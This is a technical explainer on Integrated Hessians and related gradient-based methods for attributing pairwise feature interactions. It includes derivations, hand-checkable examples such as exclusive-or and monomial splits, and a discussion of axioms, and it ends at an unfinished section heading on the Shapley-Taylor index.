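# Integrated Hessians and gradient-based attribution of pairwise feature interactions

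## What a pairwise attribution has to explain

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a patient's record) a number for its share in the output. Pairwise attribution adds a number for each pair of features, because a model may respond to two features together quite differently from how it responds to either alone. Gradient-based methods compute these numbers from derivatives of the model's output, which standard neural-network software calculates automatically. The central gradient-based method for pairs is Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*. It builds on Integrated Gradients, an older method for single features.

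Negation is a simple case. Janizek and colleagues compared how two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative handled the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and its pair scores included a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" is a negative word. A smaller network, which they trained from scratch, rated the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence. Its pair scores were mostly negative, including the one for "movie" and "bad". The pair scores suggest that the smaller network had not learned negation.

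### The model and its derivatives

For attribution, a model is a function f that takes d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number. A classifier returns a score for each class, so the user picks one class and explains its score, usually the logit, which is the raw score before conversion to a probability. Gradient-based methods work regardless of the network's internal structure, as long as f has derivatives.

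The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output in feature i, or how fast f changes as xᵢ changes and the other features stay fixed. The **gradient** is the list of all d slopes at one input. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. People who debug linear models often multiply each weight by the value of its feature, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the gradient as the natural counterpart of those weights in a deep network.

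Second derivatives describe how the slopes change. The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is the rate at which the slope in xᵢ changes as xⱼ moves. The **Hessian** is the d × d matrix of all second derivatives. Its diagonal holds the curvature of f in each feature, and its off-diagonal cells hold the mixed derivatives. For a smooth function, each pair of features appears twice with the same value.

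### Baselines and Integrated Gradients

The gradient at an input can be a poor measure of how much each feature contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is a common building block of neural networks. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a score that relies on it assigns x no credit, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

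Their remedy starts with a **baseline** x', a reference input that stands for absent features. When people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline provides the same comparison for a prediction. For images, the baseline may be a black picture, and for text, a vector of zeros in place of the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words in a network). Other common choices, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), are the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. Every score is relative to the baseline, so a different baseline can give different scores for the same prediction. Δ = x − x' denotes the difference between the input x and the baseline.

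**Integrated Gradients** (IG) moves along the straight line from baseline to input, averages the slope in feature i over that line, and multiplies by the distance that feature i has travelled:

φᵢ = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + uΔ) du

Here u is the position on the path, 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. In the example with the flat stretch, suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by Δ = 2 gives φ = 1, so the feature now gets credit for the whole rise. For a real network, a sum over typically 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

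The scores always add up to the change in output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x')

This property is called **completeness**. It follows from the chain rule. The rate at which f changes along the line is the sum of Δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ over all features, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. Completeness fixes the scale of the scores, but many different functions can have the same scores, and the scores do not show how features interact.

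### What counts as an interaction

Two features interact in a model when the effect of changing one of them depends on the value of the other. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, illustrate this with a small grid of outputs, where x₁ takes the values 1, 2 and 3 and x₂ the values 0 and 1:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1, additive | x₂ = 1, interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
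| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 110 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | 130 |

In the additive version, raising x₂ adds 20 whatever x₁ is. Changing a single output from 90 to 130 creates an interaction, because raising x₂ now adds 60 when x₁ = 3. A feature's effect can be nonlinear without any interaction. In the additive version with x₂ at 0, the output falls by 10 and then by 20 as x₁ rises.

Formally, an interaction is non-additivity. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines features i and j as interacting if f cannot be written as a sum of two functions, one that does not depend on xᵢ and one that does not depend on xⱼ. For a smooth function of numerical features, the absence of interaction means that the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere, which is why the Hessian is used to study interactions.

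Derivatives are not strictly necessary. With two features, four evaluations of the model give the second difference:

f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁', x₂) − f(x₁, x₂') + f(x₁', x₂')

The first two terms are the effect of moving x₁ from baseline to input while x₂ has its input value. The last two subtract the same effect with x₂ at its baseline. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe this second difference as the discrete counterpart of the mixed derivative. When f is smooth, the second difference equals Δ₁Δ₂ times the average of ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the rectangle whose corners are the four points.

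A nonzero second difference proves that two features interact, but features can still interact when it is zero. Tsang and colleagues give ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as an example of a non-additive function. Between the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,1), its second difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the function is linear throughout that square. With a baseline of (−1,−1), it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. When there are more than two features, the remaining ones need values too. The pair detector of Tsang and colleagues averages the squared, rescaled difference over two settings, one with the other features at their input values and one with them at the baseline.

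### Interaction is not correlation

None of these definitions refers to how the features vary together in the data. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) explain in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that interaction concerns how features behave inside the model, which is separate from whether they are correlated. Height and weight are strongly correlated, but a model that adds a term for height to a term for weight contains no interaction. Conversely, two independent coin flips interact in a model that multiplies them.

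Interaction and correlation between features are easy to confuse when the evidence is predictive accuracy. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give two cases with the target Y = X₁ + X₂ + c·X₁X₂, where both features are normally distributed with variance 1. In the first case, c = 0 and the features are independent; in the second, c = √6 and their correlation is 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance of Y, and the two together explain all of it. This is because, in the second case, the interaction adds joint predictive power while the correlation makes the features partly redundant, and the two effects cancel exactly.

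Correlation can still put interactions into a model. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal throughout the training data, then x₁² and x₁·x₂ are nearly equal too, and a model can fit the data about equally well with either. Friedman and Popescu use the term spurious interaction for one that is in the fitted model but not in the true relationship. Noise has a similar effect. Gao and Sun trained two models on separate parts of a French motor insurance data set. The second model reproduced 78% of the pattern for the first model's strongest pair, vehicle age and vehicle brand, but only 3% for its fifth strongest, vehicle age and region. A pairwise attribution method should report both interactions because both are in the model being explained, but more data is needed to tell whether they hold in the world.

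### How single-feature scores miss an interaction

Exclusive-or is the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A polynomial reproduces it on inputs of 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂

Its slopes are ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 − 2x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = 1 − 2x₁. With the baseline (0,0), the four binary inputs give:

| Input | f | Gradient at the input | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
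| (0,0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

At (1,1) the path runs through the points (u, u), where the slope in x₁ is 1 − 2u. The slope falls linearly from 1 to −1, so its average is zero and φ₁ = 0. By symmetry φ₂ = 0. IG therefore gives (1,1) the same scores as the baseline (0,0), even though at (1,1) each feature alone would raise the output by 1 and the presence of the other cancels that gain. Completeness doesn't rule out these scores, because they sum to the change in output, which is zero.

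The second difference recovers what the scores leave out:

f(1,1) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(0,0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

The two features together produce 2 less than the sum of their separate effects. The mixed derivative of the polynomial is also −2 at every point.

The same problem arises when the scores are not zero. Butler and colleagues use 3·x₁·x₂ as their standard example of an interaction. At the point (u, u) on the path from (0,0) to (1,1), this function has slope 3u in each feature, so IG gives each feature 1.5. The additive function 1.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂ gets the same scores, although setting either feature back to zero removes the whole output of the first function and only half the output of the second.

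### Three questions about a pair

"How do these two features interact?" can mean several things, and the right method depends on which one the user has in mind.

A user may want to know how the features interact for infinitesimal changes at the input itself. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) adopts this meaning, and the answer is the Hessian entry for the pair, which is −2 for the exclusive-or polynomial. ReLU networks need an adjustment because they are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. SmoothHess averages the network's output over Gaussian noise around the input and then takes the Hessian, without using a baseline.

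Another user may want to know how the features jointly produced the change in output from baseline to input. Integrated Hessians is designed for this. It applies IG to the IG scores, and so accumulates second derivatives along the whole path. For exclusive-or at (1,1), it assigns −1 in total to the pair and +1/2 to each feature alone, which sum to the true change of zero.

Measuring an interaction at the input and measuring it along a path from a baseline can give completely different answers. Janizek and colleagues trained a neural network on exclusive-or, and its output was flat around all four binary inputs, so the Hessian there was zero. Integrated Hessians still found a strong negative interaction at (1,1). For the same reason, *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026), a method for image classifiers, uses the Hessian at the input only to find pixels that interact. It then measures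 the importance of the resulting groups with gradients along a path from a baseline.

Finally, a user may want to know how one feature's score changes when another feature takes a different value. This is a natural way to ask about interactions in genetics, where a feature is a letter of DNA and changing it is a mutation. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) presents Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), a method that mutates one feature, recomputes the attributions of all the others, and records the differences. In the exclusive-or example, changing x₂ from 1 to 0 raises x₁'s IG score from 0 to 1.

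The answer to this last question can depend on which feature changes. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) compares interaction methods on the function f = x₁ + x₁·x₂². At (1,1), with the baseline (0,0), IG gives φ₁ = 4/3 and φ₂ = 2/3. Setting x₂ to zero lowers φ₁ by 1/3, to 1, while setting x₁ to zero lowers φ₂ by 2/3, to 0. The Hessian and Integrated Hessians cannot capture this difference because they both give a pair the same value in either direction.

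## Computing Integrated Hessians step by step

A feature's IG score changes when the input changes. If f is smooth enough, the score φᵢ is therefore a differentiable function of all d features, just like the model itself, and IG can explain it in the same way. Janizek and colleagues build Integrated Hessians (IH) on this observation. The cell Γᵢⱼ of the IH matrix is the IG score of feature j when the function to explain is φᵢ instead of f:

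Γᵢⱼ(x) = φⱼ(φᵢ)(x)

Both rounds use the same baseline. The cell measures how much moving feature j from its baseline value to its input value contributed to the score of feature i.

### Deriving the formula

Let s be the path position in the inner round, which produces φᵢ, and t the path position in the outer round, which explains φᵢ:

φᵢ(x) = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + sΔ) ds

Γᵢⱼ(x) = Δⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ (x' + tΔ) dt

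The outer line needs the slope of φᵢ in xⱼ. Suppose that i and j are different features. The factor Δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ' does not contain xⱼ, so only the integral responds when xⱼ changes. Raising xⱼ by a small amount ε shifts the path point x' + sΔ by only sε, because the baseline end of the path stays where it is. The chain rule turns this into a factor s:

∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ (x) = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ s · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x' + sΔ) ds

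The outer round needs this slope at x' + tΔ, which is a distance tΔ from the baseline. Replacing Δ by tΔ gives:

∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ (x' + tΔ) = tΔᵢ · ∫₀¹ s · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x' + stΔ) ds

The product st appears because going a fraction t of the way to the input, and then a fraction s of the way to that stopping point, ends a fraction st of the way along the original line. Putting this slope into the formula for Γᵢⱼ gives the pair entry:

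Γᵢⱼ = ΔᵢΔⱼ · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x' + stΔ) ds dt  for i ≠ j

(The published appendix has sign errors in the line that makes this substitution, but its final formula is correct.)

For the self term, the factor Δᵢ does contain the variable of differentiation. The product rule therefore adds a term with the slope itself:

Γᵢᵢ = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + stΔ) ds dt + Δᵢ² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x' + stΔ) ds dt

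The slope term contains the first derivative, and the curvature term contains the second. Without the slope term, a linear model would get a matrix of zeros, since all its second derivatives are zero.

### When the derivation holds

The derivation moves a derivative inside an integral. The Leibniz integral rule allows this if the first and second derivatives of f are continuous in a region around the path and the limits of integration do not depend on x. The limits are always 0 and 1, so only continuity needs checking. Janizek and colleagues note that common activation functions such as the sigmoid, SoftPlus and GELU have continuous first and second derivatives, and that networks composed of them do too. ReLU does not, so a ReLU network first needs its ReLUs replaced with a smooth activation function.

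For some functions, the first round of IG already fails. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,1). The whole path lies on the line x₁ = x₂, where neither partial derivative exists. The IG scores are therefore undefined at this input, and the second round cannot be computed.

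### Reducing two integrals to one

The double integral requires evaluating f only along a single line, at the position u = st, so it doesn't need a grid of points. Many pairs of s and t give the same u, and their weights can be added up in advance.

Treat s and t as independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The double integral is then an average over all pairs. The product st is at most u whenever s is at most u, which has probability u. For a larger s, it is at most u only if t is at most u/s. The total probability is

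P(st ≤ u) = u + ∫ᵤ¹ (u/s) ds = u − u ln u

Its derivative, −ln u, is the density of the product. The formulas become:

Γᵢⱼ = ΔᵢΔⱼ · ∫₀¹ (−u ln u) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x' + uΔ) du  for i ≠ j

Γᵢᵢ = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ (−ln u) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + uΔ) du + Δᵢ² · ∫₀¹ (−u ln u) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x' + uΔ) du

These are exactly equal to the double integrals, and they show how much each part of the path counts:

| Path position u | Weight on second derivatives, −u ln u | Weight on slopes, −ln u |
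|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on second derivatives is zero at the baseline, peaks at u = 1/e ≈ 0.37, and falls to zero at the input. The first half of the path receives about 60% of the total weight. The last tenth receives only 2%, because a point close to the input enters the double integral only when s and t are both close to 1. An interaction that occurs only near the input therefore adds much less to the pair entry than an equally strong one over an equally long stretch in the middle of the path. Ordinary IG weights all positions equally.

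For polynomials, one rule is enough to calculate the whole matrix by hand:

∫₀¹ (−uⁿ ln u) du = 1/(n + 1)²

The integral is 1 for n = 0, 1/4 for n = 1 and 1/9 for n = 2. If the mixed derivative is a constant c, the pair entry is c·ΔᵢΔⱼ/4.

### Why the cells add up

Recall that IG is complete: the scores for any suitable function sum to the change in that function from baseline to input. In the outer round the function is φᵢ, so

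Γᵢ₁ + Γᵢ₂ + … + Γᵢd = φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x')

At the baseline, φᵢ is zero, because its factor Δᵢ is zero there. Each row of the matrix therefore sums to the IG score of its feature. The IG scores in turn sum to f(x) − f(x'), so all the cells together do too:

Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ = f(x) − f(x')

Janizek and colleagues call this property interaction completeness. It makes each cell a part of the output change, in the same unit as the output.

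The single-integral form gives an independent proof of the row sums. Let g(u) be the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ at path position u. By the chain rule, the sum over j of Δⱼ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is the derivative g'(u), so the row sum is

Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ [(−ln u) · g(u) + (−u ln u) · g'(u)] du

Integrating the part with g' by parts gives ∫₀¹ (1 + ln u) · g(u) du, since −u ln u is zero at both ends. The logarithms cancel, leaving Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ g(u) du, which is φᵢ. The uneven weights therefore affect how a row's total is split among its cells, but not the total.

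Moving the pair entries to the other side gives an expression for the self term:

Γᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Γᵢⱼ

Self-completeness means that if feature i has no interactions, every pair entry in its row is zero and its self term equals its whole IG score. Butler and colleagues show this for an additive model f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), where every pair entry is zero and each self term is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ'), the exact change that the feature caused. When features interact, the self term also contains part of the interaction, so it is not the effect of changing feature i alone.

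### The procedure

For a network with smooth activation functions, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the logit of one class. This is f.
2. Choose a baseline x' and compute Δ = x − x'.
3. Divide the path into n equal intervals and take the midpoint of each one, uₖ = (k − 1/2)/n for k = 1, …, n. Midpoints avoid u = 0, where −ln u is infinite.
4. At each point x' + uₖΔ, use automatic differentiation to compute the gradient and then the Hessian.
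5. For every cell, average the second derivatives over the n points with the weights −uₖ ln uₖ, and multiply by ΔᵢΔⱼ (on the diagonal, Δᵢ²).
6. For every diagonal cell, also average the slopes with the weights −ln uₖ, multiply by Δᵢ, and add the result.
7. Compute the IG scores separately and compare them with the row sums. Compare the sum of all cells with f(x) − f(x').
8. If several inputs make up one meaningful feature, add up the cells that belong to each pair of features.

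Step 8 matters for text because the choice of word can't be differentiated. Janizek and colleagues instead computed the interactions between the components of the word embeddings, then summed them to get one value for each pair of words. This summing doesn't change the total, so the check in step 7 still applies.

Janizek and colleagues approximate the double integral directly. They divide the ranges of s and t into k and m parts and sum over the resulting grid:

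Γᵢⱼ ≈ ΔᵢΔⱼ · (1/km) · Σₗ Σₚ (l/k)(p/m) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x' + (l/k)(p/m)Δ)

with l running from 1 to k and p from 1 to m. They also describe drawing the path positions at random as products of two uniform numbers. The grid uses the upper end of each interval, which makes the weights slightly too large. For a constant mixed derivative, the exact factor is 1/4, but a 16 × 16 grid gives 0.282, an error of 13% from 256 terms. The single sum in step 5 gives 0.252 with ten midpoints.

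The weight on slopes, −ln u, needs more care because it rises steeply near the baseline. With n midpoints, the weights average about 1 − 0.35/n instead of 1, so 50 points give an error of 0.7% when the slope is constant. Using the exact weight of each interval removes this error. By the probability formula above, the exact weight for an interval from a to b is (b − b ln b) − (a − a ln a), where a ln a is taken as zero at a = 0.

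If the check in step 7 fails, the number of points may be too small, or the network may contain an activation function without continuous derivatives. Another likely cause is a missing slope term, which the printed grid formula omits because it covers only second derivatives. Subtracting the pair entries in a row from φᵢ also gives the diagonal entry. This saves step 6, but the rows then sum to IG by construction, so the check in step 7 no longer reveals errors.

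Butler and colleagues made the comparison using a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical regression model. They fitted it to 500 noisy samples from a function of eight features that combined additive terms, one product of two features and two products of three features. They computed the IG scores directly and also from two sets of row sums, one from the Hessian formulas and one from applying the IG operation twice. With 100 path points, all three methods gave approximately the same scores, and the pair entries matched the interactions in the true function.

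Janizek and colleagues also released a Python package for these calculations, PyPI's *path explain*, which produces both attributions and interactions.

### Examples to check by hand

Take f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, with the input (1, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 8, and Δ = (1, 2). The derivatives are:

- ∂f/∂x₁ = 2 + 3x₂, which is 2 + 6u on the path
- ∂f/∂x₂ = 3x₁, which is 3u on the path
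- ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ = 3, while both diagonal second derivatives are zero

The pair entry is Γ₁₂ = 1 · 2 · 3/4 = 1.5, and Γ₂₁ is the same. The self terms consist only of their slope terms:

Γ₁₁ = 1 · ∫₀¹ (−ln u)(2 + 6u) du = 2 + 6/4 = 3.5

Γ₂₂ = 2 · ∫₀¹ (−ln u)(3u) du = 2 · 3/4 = 1.5

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Feature 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The cells sum to 8, as they should. IG gives φ₁ = ∫₀¹ (2 + 6u) du = 5 and φ₂ = 2 · ∫₀¹ 3u du = 3, which match the row sums. A program that omitted the slope term would return zeros on the diagonal, and the cells would sum to 3.

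The definition gives the same matrix without second derivatives. For a general input, the IG score of feature 1 is φ₁(x) = 2x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂. Applying IG to this function gives feature 1 a score of ∫₀¹ (2 + 3u) du = 3.5 and feature 2 a score of 2 · ∫₀¹ 1.5u du = 1.5. These two scores form the top row of the matrix.

The curvature term is zero in this example because the output is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. The term is nonzero for feature 2 in the function x₁ + x₁x₂², for which Baniecki and colleagues derive the full IH matrix. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the pair entries are 2/9 each and the self terms are 10/9 and 4/9. The self term of feature 2 is the sum of 2/9 from the slope term and 2/9 from the curvature term. The rows sum to the IG scores, 4/3 and 2/3, which total 2.

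### Exclusive-or and flat regions

The exclusive-or polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ has a mixed derivative of −2 everywhere. At (1,1) with a zero baseline, the pair entry is −2/4 = −0.5, and each self term is ∫₀¹ (−ln u)(1 − 2u) du = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The network that Janizek and colleagues trained on exclusive-or has a matrix with the same pattern:

| Function explained at (1,1) | Each self term | Each pair entry | Row sum |
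|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or polynomial | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Trained exclusive-or network | 5.48 | −5.48 | 0 |

The network's values are larger because they depend on the scale and shape of its output. In both matrices, the positive self terms and negative pair entries show that two contributions cancelled. At (0,0), every cell is zero because the input is the baseline. IH therefore distinguishes this input from the other one, even though both have the same IG scores.

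The Hessian at the input shows the interaction in the polynomial but not in the trained network, because the network's output is saturated, or flat, around all four binary inputs. The output has to curve somewhere between the inputs where it is high and those where it is low, and the path from (0,0) to (1,1) crosses that region.

A function with flat corners makes this concrete. Let h(z) = 3z² − 2z³, which rises from 0 to 1 between z = 0 and z = 1 and has zero slope at both ends. Replacing each xᵢ in the exclusive-or polynomial by h(xᵢ) leaves the outputs at the four corners unchanged. The mixed derivative is now −2 · h'(x₁) · h'(x₂), with h'(z) = 6z(1 − z), so it is zero at every corner. On the path it is −72u²(1 − u)², which reaches −4.5 halfway. The pair entry at (1,1) is

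Γ₁₂ = −72 · (1/16 − 2/25 + 1/36) = −0.74

The rows still sum to zero, so each self term is 0.74. H-Sets, the image method of Mehrotra and colleagues, flags a pair when its Hessian entry at the input exceeds a threshold. It would not flag this pair at any of the four corners.

Saturation also occurs in language models. Janizek and colleagues gave DistilBERT a series of phrases with more and more negative adjectives. It classified "a bad movie" as negative with a confidence of 0.9981, and adding "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" raised this only to 0.9984. In the longest phrase, each adjective interacted negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interacted positively with one another. A positive interaction between two negative words means that together they lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects, as expected when the score can barely fall further.

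Integrating along a path solves the problem of flat endpoints, but it uses only the derivatives on that path. The function (x₁ − x₂)⁴ also reproduces exclusive-or at the four binary inputs. Its first and second derivatives all contain the factor x₁ − x₂, which is zero on the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). With a zero baseline, IH therefore returns a matrix of zeros at (1,1), although the second difference is −2. Checking completeness does not reveal the problem, because the output change is also zero. A zero pair entry therefore does not prove that two features do not interact. Comparing the entry with the second difference takes little computation and can catch such cases.

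### The remaining axioms

Janizek and colleagues also show that IH satisfies several axioms that they consider necessary for any interaction method. Most follow directly from the corresponding axioms of IG.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction sensitivity | If only features i and j differ from the baseline and the output changes, then Γᵢᵢ + Γⱼⱼ + 2Γᵢⱼ equals that change and all other cells are zero | Credit for features that stayed at their baseline values |
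| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same matrix | Scores that depend on how the network is built |
| Interaction linearity | The matrix of a·f + b·g is a times the matrix of f plus b times the matrix of g | Scores for an ensemble that differ from the weighted sum of its members' scores |
| Symmetry preservation | If features i and j are interchangeable in f and have equal input values and equal baseline values, then Γₖᵢ = Γₖⱼ for any other feature k | Different treatment of features with identical roles |
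| Interaction symmetry | Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ | A score that depends on which feature comes first |

Sensitivity holds because every pair entry contains the factor ΔᵢΔⱼ and every self term the factor Δᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value has only zeros in its row and column. Implementation invariance holds because the formulas use only the derivatives of f. Neural Interaction Detection, an older method that infers interactions from a network's weights, lacks this property. Janizek and colleagues note that two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers, in which case Neural Interaction Detection would give them different scores.

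Linearity lets us analyse a model one term at a time. In the example 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, the term 2x₁ contributes 2 to Γ₁₁ and nothing to the other cells, while 3x₁x₂ contributes 1.5 to each of the four cells. Squared scores, such as those in the pair detector of Tsang and colleagues, are not linear, because doubling the model's output quadruples them.

Janizek and colleagues state that symmetry preservation holds for every feature k, but it can fail when k is i or j. For example, the two features of the exclusive-or polynomial are interchangeable, yet Γ₁₁ = 0.5 and Γ₁₂ = −0.5. Interaction symmetry holds because the second derivatives are continuous, so the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

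IH is not the only method that satisfies the axioms. In the comparison by Janizek and colleagues, the Shapley-Taylor index, a game-theoretic score computed by switching features between their input and baseline values, also satisfies them. Sarpong and Commey credit Janizek and colleagues with a theorem that IH is unique, but the theorem they cite concerns the number of path points needed for an accurate approximation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that even the original uniqueness claim for IG, which scores single features, has counterexamples, and they prove uniqueness under several other sets of axioms. The case for IH therefore depends on whether its way of dividing credit suits the question.

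## How credit is divided between pairs and single features

Interaction completeness fixes the sum of the cells in the IH matrix, but not how much of that sum goes to pairs and how much to single features. Take f = x₁x₂ with the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), so that the output rises by 1. Many different matrices account for this rise, including these three:

| | Each self term | Each pair entry | Pair total | Row sum |
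|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the pair | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| IH | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything to the single features | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In all three, the rows also sum to the IG scores. IH assigns only half of the output change to the pair and a quarter to each feature, although neither feature changes the output while the other is at its baseline value.

### How IH splits a monomial

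A monomial is a product of powers, such as x₁²x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that the way IH splits a monomial depends only on its exponents. Write the exponents as m₁, …, m_d, their sum as |m| and the monomial as x^m, and let the baseline be zero. At path position u, the slope in feature i multiplied by xᵢ is mᵢ · u^(|m|−1) · x^m. Averaging over u gives

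φᵢ = (mᵢ/|m|) · x^m

IG therefore divides the value of a monomial in proportion to the exponents. Since φᵢ is the same monomial times a constant, the second round of IG simply multiplies it by mⱼ/|m|:

Pair total: 2Γᵢⱼ = (2mᵢmⱼ/|m|²) · x^m

Self term: Γᵢᵢ = (mᵢ²/|m|²) · x^m

These fractions are also probabilities. Suppose someone draws two features with replacement, with probability mᵢ/|m| of drawing feature i each time. The pair's share is the chance of drawing i and j in either order, and the self term's share is the chance of drawing i twice. For a nonzero baseline, the rule applies to monomials in xᵢ − xᵢ'.

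Because IH is linear, the rule determines its scores for every polynomial. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this result to analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series around the baseline. They add a continuity condition, which requires the scores of a function's Taylor polynomials to converge to the function's score as the degree increases. IH is the only linear method that satisfies this condition and splits monomials by the rule above. Because this uniqueness result assumes the rule, it doesn't justify it.

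For x₁x₂x₃ at (1,1,1), IH gives each pair a total of 2/9 and each self term 1/9. Unequal exponents shift more credit to the self terms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ to argue that IG is more discerning than an equal division, because it attributes 100/101 of the value to feature 1. IH gives feature 1's self term (100/101)², or 98% of the value, and the pair only 2%. For a monomial in two features, the pair total never exceeds half of the value.

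Sums of monomials can go wrong more seriously, because their pair totals can cancel. Consider

f = x₁x₂ − (9/8)x₁²x₂

at (1,1), where the output is −1/8. The output is zero whenever either feature is zero, so the whole change is due to the combination. The first monomial contributes 1/2 to the pair total, and the second contributes −(9/8) · (4/9) = −1/2. The pair total is therefore zero. The self terms are 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 for feature 1 and 1/4 − 1/8 = +1/8 for feature 2. Someone reading this matrix would conclude that the features act independently and in opposite directions, when in fact neither does anything alone.

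In the path formula, the mixed derivative is 1 − 9u/4, which is positive up to u = 4/9 and negative after that. When weighted by −u ln u, the positive and negative parts happen to cancel exactly.

### Pure interactions and the baseline test

The argument against giving x₁x₂ any self terms rests on the idea of a **pure interaction**. This is a function that depends on every feature in a group and on no others, and is zero whenever any feature in the group is at its baseline value. Both x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ − (9/8)x₁²x₂ are pure interactions of features 1 and 2 when the baseline is zero.

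Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function is a sum of pure interactions in exactly one way, with at most one for each group of features. Let x_T be the input with all features outside the group T reset to their baseline values. The part that belongs to a group S is

P_S(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(x_T), summed over all groups T inside S

The decomposition, which needs no derivatives, assigns a single feature f(x_{i}) − f(x'), the effect of moving that feature alone. It assigns a pair the second difference with all other features at baseline. For example, if the function is a + b·x₁² + c·sin x₂ + d·x₁x₂² and the baseline is zero, the constant a goes to the empty group, b·x₁² to feature 1, c·sin x₂ to feature 2 and d·x₁x₂² to the pair.

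A full account of this kind has a score for each of the 2^d groups, which is over a million for 20 features. A pairwise method has to compress it by assigning the interactions of three or more features to pairs and single features. Groups of one or two features need no such compression, so the **baseline test** requires a pairwise method to give a pure interaction of at most two features entirely to its own group. IH fails this test for x₁x₂ but passes it for single features because of self-completeness.

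The test is only as convincing as the baseline, because it relies on the idea that a feature at its baseline value is absent and that absent features cannot interact. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no input that represents absence, and that baseline methods may then be unsuitable.

### The Shapley value and the Shapley-Taylor index

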